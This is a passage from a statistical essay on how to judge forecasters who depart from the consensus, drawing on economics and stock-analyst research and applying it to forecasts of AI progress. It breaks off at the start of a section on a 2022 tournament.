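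The formula applies to averages, such as a mean Brier score or the consensus bias, but not to the slope λ, which depends on how the consensus errors vary from question to question. If a surprise raises every outcome by the same amount, the intercept absorbs it and the estimate of λ is unaffected. Only the unshared part of the errors then adds noise, so with an *r* of 0.2, 40 questions give as precise an estimate of λ as 50 independent questions with the same total variance.

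An intercept doesn't help when the surprise affects some questions more than others. A bull might be 15 points above the consensus on 20 benchmark questions and 5 points above it on 20 questions about how many companies use AI. If one advance in training then lifts all the benchmark scores 10 points above the consensus, while adoption matches the consensus, the regression gives a λ of 1, an intercept of −5 and a perfect fit. Although the regression uses 40 questions, the bull was right about only one advance. If the same benchmarks had fallen 10 points below the consensus instead, the bull's λ would have been −1, and a sceptic with the opposite gaps would have had a λ of 1 and a perfect fit.

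A separate intercept for each topic would remove this effect, but in the example it would leave nothing to estimate λ from. Analysts could instead treat each topic as a single observation. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe a test by Ibragimov and Müller that does this with blocks of time. It averages the score differences within each block, then runs an ordinary *t*-test on the averages. With five blocks, the overall mean has to be 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, instead of 1.96. For AI forecasts, the blocks could be topics that have different causes. AI's sudden progress in mathematics would then count as one event, however many mathematics questions it resolved.

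### Testing many forecasters at once

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false positive for about one in twenty forecasters who add nothing. If the 421 people in Epoch AI's survey all had no skill, about 21 would still pass (421 × 0.05).

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 421 tests, each forecaster needs a p-value below about 0.00012, or an estimate 3.85 standard errors from zero. The outlier who needed 180 questions without the correction would need about 500 with it. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th with 5% × *k*/421, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%.

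ForecastBench, where AI systems and people forecast the same questions, provides a large real case. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and entrants can see an earlier market price. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants' Brier scores with those of the market price. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

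Without the correction, an AI system from the company Cassi (p = 0.004) and the median of a group of superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the price. Dominus calculates that luck alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entrants that were not clearly worse than the price. He still takes both seriously, because other people had singled them out in July, before he ran his tests.

That argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. ForecastBench's organisers chose the superforecasters as a comparison group before any of the questions resolved. Cassi drew attention in July because it topped the same leaderboard, so its p-value still partly reflects picking the best from a large field. The superforecasters' result is weaker in another way, because it rests on 57 questions from a single day in July 2024. The analysis treats these questions as independent, but a correlation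 of 0.02 between them would make them equivalent to about 27 independent questions, and the result would no longer be significant.

Some of the 442 losses may be due to older information, because the price used for scoring was ten days newer than the one shown to entrants. An entrant's forecast might also be less accurate than the price and still improve it when the two are combined, as happened with Ada and the consensus. Dominus did not run an encompassing test to check for this.

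The choice of null hypothesis also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the null hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The test found no significant difference, but the superforecasters answered so few questions that this could easily happen even if one were more accurate.

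Multiple comparisons can mislead even when only a few forecasters are tested. Clements and Harvey tested whether each of five regular members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters added information to the panel's average probability that output would fall in the next quarter. One did, with a p-value of 0.02 under the Brier score. If none of the five had anything to add and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). For forecasts a year ahead, none added significant information.

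### Corrections for short records

Economists usually compare two forecasters' accuracy with a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, *d* is one forecaster's score minus the other's, and the test statistic is:

DM = √*n* × (mean of *d*) / σ̂

The hard part is estimating σ̂, the standard deviation of *d* adjusted for correlation over time. Someone who makes a year-ahead forecast every quarter will have several forecasts outstanding when a surprise arrives, so neighbouring values of *d* tend to move together. If the forecasts look *h* periods ahead, the usual estimate is:

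σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of *d*, and γⱼ is the covariance between values that are *j* periods apart.

The same method can test encompassing. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) explain in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the analyst only has to redefine *d* as *e*c(*e*c − *e*o), where *e*c is the consensus error and *e*o is the outlier's. If both forecasts are right on average, the expected value of this *d* is σc² − ρσcσo, the numerator of the Bates-Granger weight, which is zero when the outlier should get no weight.

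In short records, both tests find too many differences. A standard correction from 1997 multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) / *n*]

and compares the result with a *t* distribution instead of a normal one. With 20 quarterly forecasts made four quarters ahead, the multiplier is 0.82. A statistic of 2.2, which would have passed the usual threshold of 1.96, becomes 1.8 and falls short of the new threshold of 2.09.

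This correction helps but is often too small. Shin and Schor simulated equally accurate forecasters and tested them at the 5% level. With 25 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, the original test found a difference about 35% of the time, and the corrected test about 13%. The variance estimate σ̂² can also be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Harvey and colleagues found negative estimates in more than 40% of simulated samples with eight forecasts made six periods ahead. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but that makes any difference significant, however small.

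Newer "fixed-smoothing" tests allow for correlation over longer periods and raise the threshold for significance because σ̂ is uncertain. Shin and Schor show the effect using current-quarter forecasts of US growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. From 2007 to 2016, the panel's forecasts were more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. The difference was significant on three standard tests but on none of four alternative tests. One of the alternatives gave a statistic of 2.26, but with only 40 quarters of data its threshold was about 2.64.

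These corrections can't make up for missing data. In the same simulations, a fixed-smoothing test detected a real difference in accuracy 13% of the time with 75 forecasts and 81% with 1,000. The corrections also adjust for correlation over time, so they don't help when 40 AI benchmarks all resolve on the same day.

### How often economists miss recessions

A contrarian could be most useful at turning points, but these provide few independent tests. Recessions are the best-documented example. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It uses the average of private-sector forecasts as the consensus and counts any year in which output fell as a recession. The sample had 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%.

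| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they forecast | Recessions they missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better and missed 147 recessions in the earliest round. Its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of the private-sector consensus, so combining the two would have helped little. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a separate count by an economist named Brigden, in which the IMF was forecasting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they occurred. Economists also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low.

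These counts make the forecasts look worse than they were, because a point forecast doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought a recession was. In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was about 3% growth. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a 3% forecast implies a 12% chance that output will fall, which matches the historical rate. A forecaster who said 3% every year could be well calibrated and never predict a recession.

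The revisions are better evidence of inefficiency. When economists changed a country's growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to change it by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. But An and colleagues found no significant pattern of this kind in recession years, so a contrarian who exploited the slow revisions would have gained little when better forecasts mattered most.

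The reason for the misses also affects what a contrarian could add. An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack the information they need, react too slowly to news, or fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct warning would help it. If reputation is the problem, an outsider with no reputation to protect could add information just by forecasting honestly. If nobody has the information, a contrarian's correct call is probably luck.

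The 153 recessions are not independent tests either. About 40 of them occurred in 2009, during the global financial crisis, so someone who foresaw that crisis could have forecast dozens of recessions from a single insight.

### Scoring only the surprises

People often judge forecasters by whether they predicted a dramatic event, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to find good ones. If forecasters are judged only on extreme cases, their best strategy is to predict an extreme every time. The paper cites earlier work, by Denrell and Fang among others, on how such selection can discredit skilled forecasters.

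Their simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An honest forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. Another, the "extremist", also knows it but always adds 2.5, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the honest forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61.

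If you believe a yes-or-no event has probability *b*, report *p* and receive a Brier score only when the event happens, your expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)². This is lowest at *p* = 1 whatever you believe, so the score is no longer proper. False alarms are not penalized, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also points out.

Suppose a sudden jump in AI capabilities happens in one year out of ten. Every year, one forecaster gives it a 90% chance and another gives it 10%.

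| | Always 90% | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score in the year of the jump | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Brier score in each other year | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average over ten years | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster looks good only when judged on the event that happened, like the bull in the earlier example who expected ten advances and got one. Neither forecaster knows which year will be different, so neither has question-specific information.

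The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that forecast growth best over the whole period did worse than a simpler one when they scored only the quarters with the weakest growth. Strangely, when they scored only the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

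The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the predictable part was large enough, the honest forecaster won even among the extreme cases. Scoring every case avoids the dilemma. An analyst who cares mainly about big jumps can ask for the probability of a jump on every benchmark and score all the answers, including those for benchmarks that didn't jump. The analyst can also safely group cases by forecast, for example by checking how often jumps followed forecasts of 30%.

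### What a quiet period can hide

Even if every case is scored, the worse forecaster can get the better score when the record contains no turning point. Suppose the true chance of a jump is 10% a year. One forecaster correctly says 10% every year, and another says 1%. The chance that ten years will pass without a jump is 35% (0.9¹⁰). In that case, the 1% forecaster will have the better score under any proper scoring rule, and the 10% forecaster will appear to have overstated the risk.

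Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where extreme values were more common than a normal distribution implies. They used scores that emphasised extremes to compare a forecast that partly allowed for this with one that did not. When they set the threshold for an extreme value so high that few or none of the 100 observations exceeded it, the tests increasingly favoured the worse forecast, because it gave extreme values a lower probability and almost none occurred.

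Likelihood ratios measure how much a quiet period should count. A year without a jump is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely if the 1% forecaster is right, and a year with a jump is ten times as likely if the 10% forecaster is right. Ten quiet years therefore favour the 1% forecaster by only 2.6 to 1, and it takes about 24 to offset a single jump. Quiet years count much more heavily against someone who says 90% every year. Each one favours the 10% forecaster over them by 9 to 1, so two are already strong evidence.

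Average Brier scores can also be a poor guide to how useful a forecast is, because they count every year equally while most of the harm may come in one. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and prevents a loss of 20 units if a jump happens, so that it is worth taking whenever the chance of a jump is above 5%. Over ten years with one jump, someone who follows either the 10% or the 90% forecast takes the precaution every year and spends 10 units. Someone who follows the 1% forecast never takes it and loses 20. Yet the 1% forecast has an average Brier score of 0.098, far better than the 90% forecast's 0.73.

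Still, the most alarming forecast is not always the safest to follow. If the precaution costs 4 units a year, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 20%. Following the 90% forecast then costs 40 units over the decade, while following either of the others costs 20. An analyst who wants to count these costs should therefore set them before the outcomes are known and add them up over every year, including those when nothing happens.

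## What is known about contrarians outside AI

Economists and stock analysts forecast the same few quantities year after year, so researchers can check one contrarian's forecasts against dozens of outcomes. In economics, forecasters who stray far from the consensus usually keep doing so, and they tend to be less accurate than their peers. Bold stock analysts have a better record. The two groups may differ because they have different access to private information and different incentives to publish unusual forecasts.

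### Fifty economists over 26 years

Clements studied the 50 people who answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters most often between late 1990 and mid-2017. The survey ran 107 times in that period, and each person answered at least 31 times, with an average of 55. The study covers their forecasts of growth in output, consumption and investment for the current quarter and the same quarter a year later.

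A person's distance from the consensus in one survey is:

*D* = √[(*f* − *c*)′ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − *c*)]

Here *f* is the list of the person's three forecasts, *c* is the list of the panel's averages, and *S* measures how much the panel's forecasts vary and how they move together. With only one variable, *D* is the gap from the consensus divided by the panel's standard deviation. With several, it also depends on whether the person shares the panel's view of how the variables are related. In Clements's example, the forecasts of two variables each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Someone one unit above the consensus on both variables has a distance of 1.03, while someone one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second has a distance of 4.47. Accounting for how the variables are related made little difference in the real data.

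Contrarianism was a lasting trait. Clements ranked the forecasters by their average distance from the consensus in each half of the period, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.55 for current-quarter forecasts and 0.56 for year-ahead forecasts. The correlations would be near zero if every forecaster were equally likely to be the outlier in any given survey.

Many of these forecasters also used their information inefficiently. Depending on the variable, 64% to 80% failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test on their year-ahead forecasts. To see how much this mattered, Clements corrected each forecast using the person's own earlier record and ranked everyone again. The correlation between the two halves stayed at 0.53 for current-quarter distance and fell to 0.38 for year-ahead distance, so inefficiency can't fully explain why some people keep disagreeing with the panel.

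It may explain more of the lasting differences in accuracy. Before the correction, people who forecast the current quarter accurately in the first half tended to do so again in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.52. After it, the correlation was 0.36 and no longer significant at the 5% level. Forecasts a year ahead no longer showed any sign of lasting skill. But Clements's p-values imply that only about 30 people had long enough records in both halves, so the fall from 0.52 to 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

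Clements found that forecasters who stood further from the consensus tended to make larger errors. This is the opposite of what would happen if some forecasters had much better information than others, because the better-informed would stand apart from the panel and make smaller errors. The rank correlation between a person's distance from the consensus and the size of their errors was 0.93 for the current quarter and 0.77 for a year ahead. After the efficiency correction, it was still 0.72 and 0.41.

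Clements concludes that "more contrarian forecasters are not better informed", but this goes further than the correlations do. As before, let λ be the slope of the encompassing regression, here without an intercept, and let *G* be the average squared gap between an outlier and the consensus. The outlier's error is the consensus error minus the gap, and squaring and averaging gives:

outlier's mean squared error = consensus mean squared error + (1 − 2λ)*G*

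An outlier is more accurate than the consensus only if λ is above 0.5, but adds information whenever λ is above 0. Ada, the inaccurate forecaster from the first example, had a λ of 0.2 and a *G* of 500, so her mean squared error was 100 + 0.6 × 500, or 400. If every contrarian in a panel had a λ of 0.2, those furthest from the consensus would make the largest errors, but each should still get a fifth of the weight. Clements's results suggest that most contrarian economists should have received less than half the weight, but don't show whether the right weight was zero.

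### What a famous hit reveals

Forecasters usually become famous by correctly predicting an extreme outcome. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement, and supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a hunch or a single signal predict them often, and will therefore make most of the correct extreme predictions.

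A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two forecasters see the same signal, which equals the outcome plus noise with variance 1. One reports half the signal, which is the efficient forecast, while the other overreacts and reports the whole signal. Outcomes above 2 count as extreme.

| In 1,000 forecasts | Efficient forecaster | Overreactor |
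|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 23 | 23 |
| Extreme outcomes predicted | 2 | 79 |
| Correct extreme predictions | 1 | 14 |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreactor makes about ten times as many correct extreme calls as the other forecaster (14.4 against 1.4) but has twice the mean squared error. A prize for the most correct extreme calls would nearly always go to the worse forecaster.

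But the overreactor in this example is well informed. About 18% of the extreme predictions come true, eight times the normal rate. The overreactor is no more accurate than a consensus that always forecasts 0, since both have a mean squared error of 1. Yet λ is 0.5, and averaging the two forecasts halves that error.

*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst in the *Wall Street Journal* data who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last period of the data because he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he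 had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. In the laboratory, people who got wild predictions right were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes.

The field evidence is limited. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* confirms that the evidence covers only three years of quarterly forecasts, which the blog Daily Speculations dates to between mid-2002 and mid-2005. Interest rates and inflation produce few independent surprises in three years, however many people forecast them. If rates had moved differently, another analyst might have had the six hits.

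Daily Speculations also objects to the measure of success, which counts a forecast as a hit if both it and the outcome were more than 20% from the average prediction. Forecasters who scored higher on this measure tended to make larger errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The blog argues that this link is partly built in, because anyone who often makes extreme forecasts will have both more hits and larger errors. That is true, but Denrell and Fang describe the same mechanism. Their result is a good reason not to choose forecasters by their hits, but it can't show that the extreme forecasts were worthless. That would require testing whether a discounted version of those forecasts improved the consensus.

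### Reasons to stand out or to herd

Overreaction is not the only source of extreme forecasts. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show how people with identical beliefs can publish very different numbers. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and also for publicity, which goes to whoever predicts the outcome exactly. If several people do, they share it. The expected pay for publishing a forecast *x* is:

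base pay − *s*(μ − *x*)² + *bPf*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here μ is the expected outcome, *f*(*x*) is the probability of *x*, *n*(*x*) is the number of people who forecast *x*, and *P* is the value of the publicity. The employer sets *s*, the reward for accuracy, and *b*, the reward for publicity.

If forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy, they all forecast the mean, μ. If they are rewarded only for publicity, they spread out until the number of people making each forecast is proportional to its probability, because a forecast with fewer people relative to its probability attracts more. With 100 forecasters and a 5% chance that output will fall by 1%, five will forecast that fall, though all five privately think it very unlikely. If it happens, the press will celebrate those five, even though they knew no more than the other 95.

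When both rewards matter, forecasts cluster more closely around μ, and the forecasters who gain most from publicity make the forecasts furthest from it. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which mostly use forecasts for their own planning, were 0.37 percentage points from the consensus on average. Independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, were 0.82 points away. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than 1% of the variation in direction, so independents were not generally more bullish or more bearish.

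This evidence for strategy is indirect, since independents might also have fewer resources or less conventional models. But a second study, by Mitchell and Pearce, also found signs that independents made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions, in interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel. Denrell had chosen that newspaper's forecasts partly because he thought the panelists had no strategic incentive to make radical predictions.

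The model assumes that publicity goes to people who turn out to be right. Laster and colleagues also describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which extreme views attract attention whether or not they come true. A journalist who wants a bullish or bearish view for a story knows whom to call, so forecasters can get publicity by being consistently high or consistently low. Carla, who was always 15 points above the consensus, would be a good source for such a journalist, whether or not she believed her forecasts.

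As forecasters' careers advance, their forecasts can move toward the consensus or away from it. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in a *Business Week* survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, the data covered 118 economists from 1971 to 1992, and ten more years moved a forecast of output growth another 0.22 points from the consensus. However, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on that survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Reputation may have had a different effect because *Business Week* names its forecasters and the Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't.

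Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse both motives in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Forecasters who want to seem well informed, and whose audience takes their forecasts at face value, will shift them towards what everyone expected beforehand. Once the audience allows for this, the forecasts become vaguer but are no longer biased. A winner-take-all contest instead makes forecasters exaggerate their differences. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015) explains that being the best brings far more attention than being second best, so it can be worth taking a small chance of being the only winner.

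Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, looked for these motives by comparing how forecasters treat public and private information. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too little weight to public information and too much to private information. Members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave too little weight to the previous consensus, which they could all see, and overreacted to the rest of their information. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it publishes five years later, showed neither bias.

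Psychology could also produce overreaction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individuals overreact to news while the consensus underreacts, and attributed the overreaction to how people form beliefs. Gemmi and Valchev reply that such theories imply overreaction to public news too, and they found none. The comparison with the Federal Reserve is less decisive, because its staff may be better forecasters.

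Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' true beliefs are 20–80% less dispersed than their published forecasts. They also find that this exaggeration makes the consensus 30–100% more precise, because errors in private information cancel out across the group, unlike errors in public information.

Contrarians have less to add to a group whose members are already trying to stand out. In the earlier example, ten forecasters each average a public signal and a private one. If they raise the weight on their private signals from 50% to 80%, each person's mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.68, but the mean squared error of their average forecast falls from 0.275 to 0.104. A newcomer who relies entirely on a fresh private signal then deserves a weight of 0.09, down from 0.22.

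### Bold stock analysts

Stock analysts who forecast company earnings can learn things about a company that others have missed, for example by talking to its suppliers. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies a forecast as bold if it is above or below both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, and as herding if it is between the two. Bold forecasts were more accurate on average and seemed to contain more of the analyst's private information. Analysts with a better record, more experience and a larger employer were more likely to make them.

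This definition depends on which direction an analyst moves, so a forecast can be bold and still be close to the consensus. It also applies to each new forecast, not to a person's habitual distance from the group. An analyst who has just learned something may look bold next to colleagues who haven't yet updated. Clement and Tse's result is therefore compatible with Clements's finding that habitual outliers are inaccurate.

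Analysts also tend to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests for this by checking how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high. Unbiased forecasts would be too high about half the time, and herding would make them too high less often, because analysts would stay too close to the consensus. In fact, forecasts above the consensus were usually too high, and those below it were usually too low. The analysts' private information pointed in the right direction, but they overstated it. In an encompassing regression, this would appear as a λ between 0 and 1.

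Some analysts move the consensus. *Following the Leader* (Cooper, Day and Lewis, 2001) classed analysts as leaders if their forecasts came after a quiet period and other analysts published theirs soon afterwards. Share prices reacted more to leaders' forecasts than to followers' forecasts. *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Market Price Discovery* (Gleason and Lee, 2003) compared revisions that brought new information with revisions that only moved towards the consensus. It found that investors didn't distinguish between them enough, and prices kept drifting in the direction of the informative revisions after analysts had published them.

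Other analysts may move towards an outlying earnings forecast because of the forecaster's reputation, so a later shift in the consensus doesn't prove that the forecast was right. Price reactions have the same weakness, though a lasting price drift is harder to explain that way. Only the company's actual earnings, which are reported every quarter, can show whether the forecast was right.

*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts. Junior analysts may therefore need stronger evidence before they depart from the consensus, in which case their bold forecasts deserve more weight than those of senior analysts.

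### Weighting people by their contribution

Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose a way to find useful forecasters without relying on their individual accuracy.

1. For each resolved question, calculate the group's score with and without a given person, and take the difference as that person's contribution.
2. Average the contributions over all the questions the person answered, and drop everyone whose average is zero or negative.
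3. Combine the remaining people's forecasts on new questions, with weights proportional to their average contributions.

Suppose two people always give events a 20% chance and a third always gives 80%. The group's average is 40% with the third person and 20% without. When an event happens, including the third person improves the group's Brier score by 0.28, from 0.64 to 0.36. When it doesn't, including them worsens the score by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16. If 40% of the events happen, including them improves the score by 0.04 on average. Yet their own Brier score is 0.40, much worse than the 0.28 of the other two, so a method that weighted people by accuracy would give them the least weight.

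Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. It beat both simple averaging and weighting forecasters by their individual accuracy. It also worked on the European Central Bank's survey of economic forecasters. Budescu and Chen attribute the gains to people who consistently outperformed the group.

The example also shows a limitation of contribution weights, which is that forecasters can earn weight by correcting a bias in the consensus as well as by having information about specific questions. The outlier who always says 80% knows nothing about individual events and contributes only because the other two forecasters are too low on average. If that bias disappears, the outlier will keep earning weight until enough new questions resolve to show the change.

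The method is also harder to use with large groups. One person among 421 moves the average by only 1/421 of their distance from the rest, so an analyst has to compare hundreds of small, noisy estimates. If all the resolved questions come from a year of unusually fast progress, the method will keep the forecasters who expected fast progress and drop the sceptics, and it will do the reverse after an unusually slow year.

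### The surprisingly popular answer

Contribution weights require a past record. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs only one question and no known answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" method asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose, for illustration, that 65% answer yes and on average expect 80% of the group to agree. The other 35% answer no, but they know that yes is a common mistake and expect 70% to give that answer. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70%, or 76.5%. Only 65% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and is the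 surprisingly popular answer.

The theory behind this compares two possible worlds, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Each answer gets a larger share of the vote in the world where it is correct. People don't know for certain which world they are in, so their predictions of an answer's vote share fall between its shares in the two worlds. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predict on average.

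Across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. But those questions already had answers, which some of the people asked knew, whereas nobody can know a future event that way. *Does the "Surprisingly Popular" Method Yield Accurate Crowd Predictions?* (Rutchick and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies on American football, basketball and the 2018 US midterm elections. When the researchers restricted the method to people who had shown expertise, it did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions.

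A minority can also know that it is a minority without being right. If 2% of a group believe that the Earth is flat and everyone predicts that 1% will say so, "flat" is surprisingly popular. AI bulls and AI sceptics both usually know that most people disagree with them, and each group has an explanation for why it thinks the majority is wrong. Both would probably predict that they were in the minority, as did the people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, whichever side was better informed.

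### Why simple averages are hard to beat

A method that gives contrarians special weight is useful only if it beats the simple average, and it often doesn't. In the Blue Chip data, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none did so in both. This is only weak evidence against lasting skill, because lists of four and ten firms drawn at random from the 38 would have no firm in common 28% of the time. Outside economics, *Predicting Experimental Results* describes 208 academics who predicted how 15 treatments would work in an experiment, and their average was more accurate than 96% of them.

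A simple average of forecasts often beats more sophisticated combinations, which is more surprising than the average beating individual forecasters. In theory, weights that reflect each person's accuracy and the correlations between errors should always do at least as well as equal weights. Stock and Watson (2004) called this the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*.

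Much of the explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights. If the gaps between forecasts are normally distributed, estimating *k* weights from *n* questions raises the expected error variance on new questions by a fraction of:

*k*/(*n* − *k* − 1)

Ten forecasters whose weights add up to one have nine free weights. The penalty for estimating those weights from 40 past questions is 9/30, or 30%. If the ten are about equally good, unequal weights can help only a little, and the combination with estimated weights will be much worse than the simple average.

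The penalty is smaller for someone who only wants to weight one outlier. The earlier outlier, with errors twice the size of the consensus errors and a correlation of 0.3, could cut the error variance from 100 to 95.8. After 20 questions, the penalty of 1/18 would raise the variance to 101, which is worse than ignoring the outlier. After 40 questions, it would be 98.3. The break-even point is about 25 questions, so a reader can benefit from giving a contrarian a small weight long before reaching the 180 questions needed for a good chance of a statistically significant result.

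In *Combining Expert Forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested many methods of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. Few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence for improvement was stronger for inflation. Budescu and Chen's success came partly from the same survey, so it may depend on the choice of variables and years.

### What carries over to AI

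The relation between accuracy and λ follows from algebra, so it holds for AI forecasts too. But the finding that forecasters further from the consensus tend to be less accurate depends on the consensus having little bias. Carla's λ was 0.67 without an intercept, and her mean squared error was 75, against 150 for the consensus, simply because the consensus was too low on every question.

Economic forecasts seldom have so large a bias for long. Gemmi and Valchev report that average errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were close to zero for most variables. The main exception was interest rates, where forecasts were consistently too high, probably because rates kept trending downwards. Anyone who always forecast lower rates than the consensus would have looked unusually well informed. AI capabilities also have a strong trend, so contrarians of this kind are more likely in forecasts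 of AI than in forecasts of economic growth. If the trend slows and the consensus continues to extrapolate it, the contrarians who look well informed will be sceptics.

Denrell and Fang's warning also depends on how rare extreme outcomes are. In the earlier example, the overreactor had twice the mean squared error of the efficient forecaster. If the variance of outcomes were four times as large and the signal just as noisy, the efficient forecaster would give the signal a weight of 0.8, and the overreactor's mean squared error would be only 25% higher. Someone who repeatedly predicts dramatic change may be making only a small mistake in a field where such change is common, but would be making a much larger one about inflation in a stable economy.

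Evidence from stock analysts is probably most relevant to people who work at AI companies, who can see the results of training runs and internal tests before outsiders do, much as an analyst may hear early about a company's sales. Those results may be disappointing or impressive, so a sceptical insider deserves the same attention as a bullish one. An outsider who disagrees with the consensus after reading the same published benchmarks as everyone else is more like one of Clements's economists.

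Insiders and outsiders both have reasons to exaggerate. A company can attract investors with a bold forecast, and a commentator can build an audience as a reliable bull or sceptic. Comparing someone's public forecasts with their answers to an anonymous survey is one check, but it isn't foolproof. Gemmi and Valchev note that many economists give the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters the same numbers they publish elsewhere, because it is convenient. Tournament prizes also affect what people forecast. Paying every entrant according to a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts, whereas a single prize for first place encourages entrants to move away from the crowd, even if they are scored by the same rule.

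## Resolved AI forecasts from panels and tournaments

Few AI forecasts have resolved. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check a forecaster's calibration without outcomes. Organised forecasting of AI benchmarks is also recent. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest from 2021 to 2023. Most of the usable evidence on outliers comes from three other panels: a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a survey by the website AI Digest about progress in 2025, and LEAP.

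### The 2022 tournament

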